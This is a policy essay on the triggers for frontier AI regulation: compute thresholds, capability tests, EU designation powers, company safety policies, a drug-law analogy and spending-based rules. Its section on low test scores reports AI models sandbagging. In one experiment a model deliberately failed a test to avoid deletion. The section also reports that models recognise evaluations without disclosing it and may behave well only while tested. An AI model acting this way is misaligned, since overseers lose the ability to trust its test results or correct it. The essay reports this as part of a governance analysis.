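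Companies can test their own models most cheaply, but they have the most to gain from a low score. Citing an earlier AI rule in New York, Bommasani and colleagues warn that a policy may fail if each company alone decides whether the policy covers it. Independent testers avoid this problem but need access to the model, expert staff and time.

Duties that begin only at release may come too late, since one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, requires safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability and during development for one with "Critical" capability.

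### The EU's capability test and the power to designate models

The AI Act already contains a capability-based trigger, although its threshold of 10^25 operations gets more attention. Under *Article 51*, the test is whether a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption that it does. *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the European Commission once its model meets the capability test. On this wording, a provider whose model met the test with 5 × 10^24 operations would still have to notify the Commission.

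Such a provider would struggle to know that it had reached the standard, because the article refers to "indicators and benchmarks" without naming any or setting a pass mark. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes a method based on principal components analysis. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a regulator can combine many scores into one number:

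S = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ

Here each b is a model's score on one benchmark, adjusted to a common scale. The simplest version of the method sets the weights, w, so that S captures as much of the difference between models as possible. The regulator can then compare a model's S with that of the leading models.

A single number of this type measures general ability, which suits the Act's definition, but it can miss a specialised danger. A model trained on biological data might design toxins well and fail at everything else. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, acknowledge the same weakness in their own definition of frontier AI, which covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. They suggest adding separate thresholds for particular risks, so that meeting any one of them would bring a system into scope.

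Because the Act compares models with the leading ones, a model can drop out of the top group without becoming any safer. Relative compute thresholds have the same weakness. Replacing compute with capability solves this problem only if the threshold stays fixed at a stated level of danger.

The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, a law firm's copy of Annex XIII to the Act, sets out seven criteria for this decision:

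- the number of parameters
- the size or quality of the training data
- training compute, or an estimate based on figures such as cost or energy use
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and its access to tools
- impact on the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
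- the number of registered end users

Only one of the seven criteria is mainly about what the model can do. Three measure the resources behind it, and two measure how widely people use it. The Commission can therefore designate a model that was cheap to build but has unusual abilities, or a widely used one with ordinary abilities, but a provider can't predict the result by adding up the criteria. A designated provider can ask for reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

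The Commission can evaluate a model itself instead of accepting the provider's test results. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand access for this purpose and, if necessary, require the provider to withdraw the model, as the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes draft rules on how the Commission would select independent experts for these evaluations.

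### Capability thresholds in companies' own policies

Companies have gone further than legislators in describing dangerous abilities. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve company safety policies it compared in December 2025. Most cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The thresholds for biological and similar weapons differ in what testers compare the model's help with.

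| Policy | What the model must be able to do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use such a weapon | Not stated in the threshold |
| OpenAI, version 2, "High" | Give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Help people with low to medium resources cause additional harm on a severe scale | A situation without generative AI |
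| Meta | "Uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Apparently, whatever else is available |

OpenAI compares models with a fixed 2021 baseline, so its threshold doesn't change as other models are released. A model that gives a novice dangerous help would still exceed it in 2030, even if ten other models gave the same help. Under Meta's wording, a company could argue that its model no longer "uniquely" enables an attack once a rival has released an equally helpful one, so the threshold would become easier to avoid as dangerous models became more common. A reasonable argument for Meta's approach is that restricting one of several equivalent models may prevent little harm, but this depends on the other models remaining available.

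These thresholds already have some legal force. The EU's code of practice, as quoted by METR, requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess such thresholds. Both use compute to help decide which models the rules cover, then let each company choose its own capability thresholds. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, objects that all three leading developers have weakened or worked around their own commitments in the past two years. A company can revise its policy much faster than a legislature can revise a statute, so it can quickly replace an outdated test, but it can also quickly weaken a threshold that has become inconvenient.

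### Why a low score proves little

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, but it can measure most capabilities only after much of the training is done. Testing at intervals during training shortens the delay. If a developer tests a model at 10^25 operations and again each time the total doubles, it will run seven tests before reaching 10^27. An ability that appears just after a test could still go unnoticed until compute has doubled again.

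Results also depend on how hard the testers try. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that many techniques applied after training, such as better prompts and fine-tuning, can improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. Testing a model without them will therefore underestimate what users can achieve with it.

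Repeated attempts matter most when it is easy to recognise success, as in hacking. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts looks weak when tested once, but it has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty. A pass mark of 50% therefore means little unless the law also limits the number of attempts. The law should also state which tools the model gets and how much inference compute testers may use, and allow for attackers who can afford more.

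A developer that wants its model to score low can choose weak prompts, stop after a few attempts, or not test at all. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a trigger based on dangerous properties would give developers a perverse incentive not to investigate or disclose them. This is a serious problem because much of what governments currently know about these properties comes from the developers' own tests. Requiring tests and having others repeat them independently would reduce the problem, but someone would still have to decide, before any results are known, which developers must take them.

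The model itself may also deliberately underperform. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes an experiment in which a model worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. The article also cites tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Looking for open statements of suspicion would therefore miss most cases of evaluation awareness.

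In December 2026 the institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Alignment evaluations examine how a model chooses to behave, and *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes their methods. A model that suspects it is being tested can behave well until the test ends, so its good behaviour becomes weak evidence of what it would do elsewhere.

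The finding has less effect on capability tests. Suspecting a test does not help a model break into a computer if it lacks the ability, so a high score is still good evidence of ability unless the model cheated. A low score is harder to interpret because the model could have held back. The figure does not show that it did, or even that it can tell tests from real use, since a model that suspected a test in every conversation would also produce a figure close to 100%.

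Testers can look for hidden ability by giving the model hints or by fine-tuning a copy of it on a few solved examples. If the score rises sharply after very little training, the ability was probably there already. Testers can also compare the model's score with the scores of models trained with similar compute. Even with these checks, a law should treat a high score as enough to impose duties but be more cautious about treating a low score as proof that none are needed.

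### When the test itself ages

A benchmark saturates when the leading models all score close to the maximum. Saturation is most damaging under a relative definition such as the EU's, because a regulator can no longer tell from the scores which models are the most advanced. If ten models score between 97% and 99%, the differences may be due to chance or errors in the answer key.

Saturation matters less when the pass mark represents a fixed level of danger. If a score of 60% indicates the ability to carry out a serious cyberattack, a model that scores 99% is still dangerous. But an inexpensive test often measures something easier than the ability that worries legislators. A written biology exam may separate dangerous models from harmless ones while few models can pass it. Once every chatbot can, the trigger becomes over-inclusive because it covers models that would be little help in a laboratory.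 Published questions can also end up in training data, which raises scores without improving the underlying ability.

A regulator can replace old test questions with secret ones, but it has to show that the new test is as difficult as the old one, because a harder or easier test would change the standard for passing without anyone deciding to change it. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to give this work to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would develop and regularly update a definition based on relevant capabilities.

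### A precedent from drug law

American drug law has used a test of effects since 1986. The main statute lists banned drugs by name, and chemists learned to change a molecule slightly so that it had a similar effect but was not on the list. Congress responded with the Federal Analogue Act, which treats an unlisted substance intended for human consumption like the most strictly controlled drugs if it is a "controlled substance analogue". The definition has three parts:

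- Its chemical structure is substantially similar to that of a drug in one of the two strictest categories.
- Its stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect is substantially similar to or greater than that of such a drug.
- The seller claims or intends that it has such an effect.

Most courts require similar structure and at least one of the other two conditions. Without the structural condition, the law might cover alcohol or caffeine. The condition about effect excludes molecules that resemble a banned drug only in structure.

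Critics object that "substantially similar" is too vague for a criminal law, which must give people fair notice of what it forbids. Chemists have no agreed measure of similarity. In 1992 a federal court in Colorado dismissed charges over a drug called AET partly because experts disagreed about whether its structure was similar enough. Other courts have usually rejected the vagueness objection.

The Supreme Court considered the Act in *McFadden v. United States* (2015). Stephen McFadden had sold "bath salts", powders containing unlisted stimulants, and compared their effects with those of illegal drugs. The Court held that prosecutors had to prove either that the defendant knew the substance was controlled, even if he did not know what it was, or that he knew which substance he was selling and the features that made it an analogue, even if he did not know that the law covered it. The Court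 reasoned that this requirement reduced any vagueness in the Act because it protects people who do not know what they are selling.

SB 1047 briefly contained a similar idea. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the version that California's Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect "similar or greater performance" to that of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Because the year was fixed, the law would have covered later models that reached this performance with less compute, even if the leading models had become more capable by then. Legislators later replaced this clause with the $100 million cost condition, which narrowed the bill.

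Besides containing a vague phrase, the clause would have required developers to compare their models with a 2024 model above 10^26, and nobody had released one. The Center for Data Innovation identifies xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model above that threshold. A named reference model, a published set of tests and a numerical margin would have been much clearer.

Vagueness is a weaker objection to AI reporting duties than to drug prosecutions, because courts generally tolerate more of it in civil rules for businesses. It still matters to companies planning releases. ARI (2026) reports that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models based on "unspecified criteria", which gives developers even less notice than "substantially similar" would. A regulator could instead rule on similarity in advance. LawAI compares this to generic drugs, whose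 manufacturers can get a less rigorous review if they show that their product is sufficiently similar to an approved one.

Copying the knowledge requirement from *McFadden* into AI law would be a mistake. A drug dealer usually has to know what a product does in order to sell it, but an AI developer can sell a general-purpose model without testing whether it can help with a weapon. If duties depended on what the developer knew, the safest legal strategy would be to skip those tests.

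### Triggers based on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose to avoid these problems by regulating large AI developers. Their sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare this with financial regulation, where a product's safety depends on how the firm behaves every day. A medicine, by contrast, does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

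An entity-based law can cover risks that no test of a single model would reveal. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also combine a capable agent that knows little about pathogens with a weaker model that knows a lot, or run hundreds of small models together. An entity-based law would also cover those Claude models that took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

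A trigger based on the company also makes some duties easier to write. If a law requires a report on each new model, someone has to decide whether a fine-tuned or expanded version is new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have companies report at regular intervals on any major new abilities in their systems, and report important decisions in between. These duties would apply however a company divided its products into models.

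The sample wording still uses some technical definitions. It applies to spending on certain research, described with phrases such as "deep neural networks or comparable machine learning architectures" and "extensive, diverse datasets". A company could dispute whether robotics research or specialised chip design counts. But the wording mentions neural networks only after "particularly", so a new architecture would not automatically fall outside it.

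A company might also divide its spending among several subsidiaries to avoid the trigger. American law can already treat related companies as one, for example in banking and labour, and SB 53 likewise counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect evasion to be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms.

The state laws use revenue, which is easier to check than research spending but measures something else. A laboratory that raises $3 billion from investors and sells nothing would exceed the spending trigger but would be exempt from California's heavier duties because it has no revenue. A supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales and a small AI team would exceed California's revenue figure, but the law would cover it only if it also trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Bommasani and colleagues object that general measures of company size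 include established firms merely exploring AI and miss small companies that can build influential models, such as DeepSeek. Requiring both the revenue and the compute conditions addresses the first problem but not the second.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. That is plausible if the aim is to cover those companies. If the aim is to cover models above a fixed level of danger, a spending threshold may become outdated even faster than a compute threshold, because the price of compute also falls. Suppose better methods reduce the compute needed for a capability by a factor of 2.8 a year, and the price of an operation halves every two years. The cost of developing that capability then falls about fourfold a year, from $1 billion to about $16 million after three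 years.

The two authors respond to this objection by acknowledging that if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, entity-based regulation would still be necessary but might not be adequate. They admit they have no very good answer for the remaining risks. In their view, strict limits on who may possess or use such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation, so they put more weight on making critical infrastructure resilient.

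### Using a filter before a test

Several of these proposals fit together if compute or spending determines which developers to examine, and test results then determine their obligations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* and Bommasani and colleagues also support Heim and Koessler's idea of using compute as a first filter.

The next table compares the options for an invented population of 1,000 models, 40 of them dangerous. The compute filter selects 150 models, including 30 of the dangerous ones. The test detects 90% of the dangerous models it examines and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

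| Rule for imposing heavy duties | Dangerous, covered | Dangerous, missed | Harmless, covered | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 30 | 10 | 120 | 0 |
| Test every model | 36 | 4 | 48 | 1,000 |
| Compute filter, then test | 27 | 13 | 6 | 150 |

Adding a test after the filter removes 95% of the models the filter wrongly included, but it also misses three more that should be covered. The test can't recover the ten that the filter missed. A layered law therefore needs a filter broad enough to miss few models, which is reasonable if selection leads only to notification and testing.

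A regulator can also use test results to keep a compute threshold current. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) rejects capability tests as the main trigger for pausing AI development because they miss unknown dangers, but proposes using a broad set of tests to recalibrate a compute threshold. If a developer used 4 × 10^25 operations to reach a score that previously took 10^26, the regulator would lower the threshold in proportion, with a safety margin for errors in the tests.

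A law could cover any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^25 operations or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to test every new model, including unreleased ones, and the regulator could repeat the tests. If a model completed at least 50 of 100 realistic hacking tasks, its developer would face heavier duties, such as stronger security and independent checks of the model's safeguards.

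| | Large laboratory | Start-up | Security firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending on AI research | $4 billion | $60 million | $2 million |
| New model | Small model distilled from a larger one | General chatbot | Open-weight model fine-tuned for hacking |
| Training compute | 4 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^24 originally, plus 10^21 |
| Hacking tasks completed | 63 | 18 | 57 |
| Above California's 10^26? | No | No | No |
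| Above the EU's 10^25? | No | Yes | No |
| Selected under the layered law? | Yes, by spending | Yes, by compute | No |
| Result | Heavier duties | Notification and testing only | No duties |

The laboratory's small model is below both existing compute thresholds, but the layered law covers it because of the company's spending. Without the test, the law would treat this model like the laboratory's harmless ones.

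The start-up's chatbot exceeds the EU threshold, so the start-up would currently have to accept the duties for systemic risk or argue that they should not apply. Under the layered law, it pays for one set of tests and can then continue, but should test again if it gives the model new tools or trains it much further. As a related safeguard, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting technically skilled regulators grant exemptions quickly.

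The security firm's model is almost as good at hacking as the laboratory's, but the law doesn't cover it. At $1 per 10^18 operations, the fine-tuning cost about $1,000, so a filter low enough to include the firm would also include many students and hobbyists. A power to designate individual models, like the Commission's, would let the regulator act after a tip-off or an incident, but probably not before.

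The regulator may have a better chance before the original model is published. If its publisher is a company that spends over $1 billion a year, the layered law would have covered that company and could require it to fine-tune a copy for hacking and test the result before publishing the parameters. President Biden's executive order similarly included dangerous abilities that a model "could be easily modified to exhibit".
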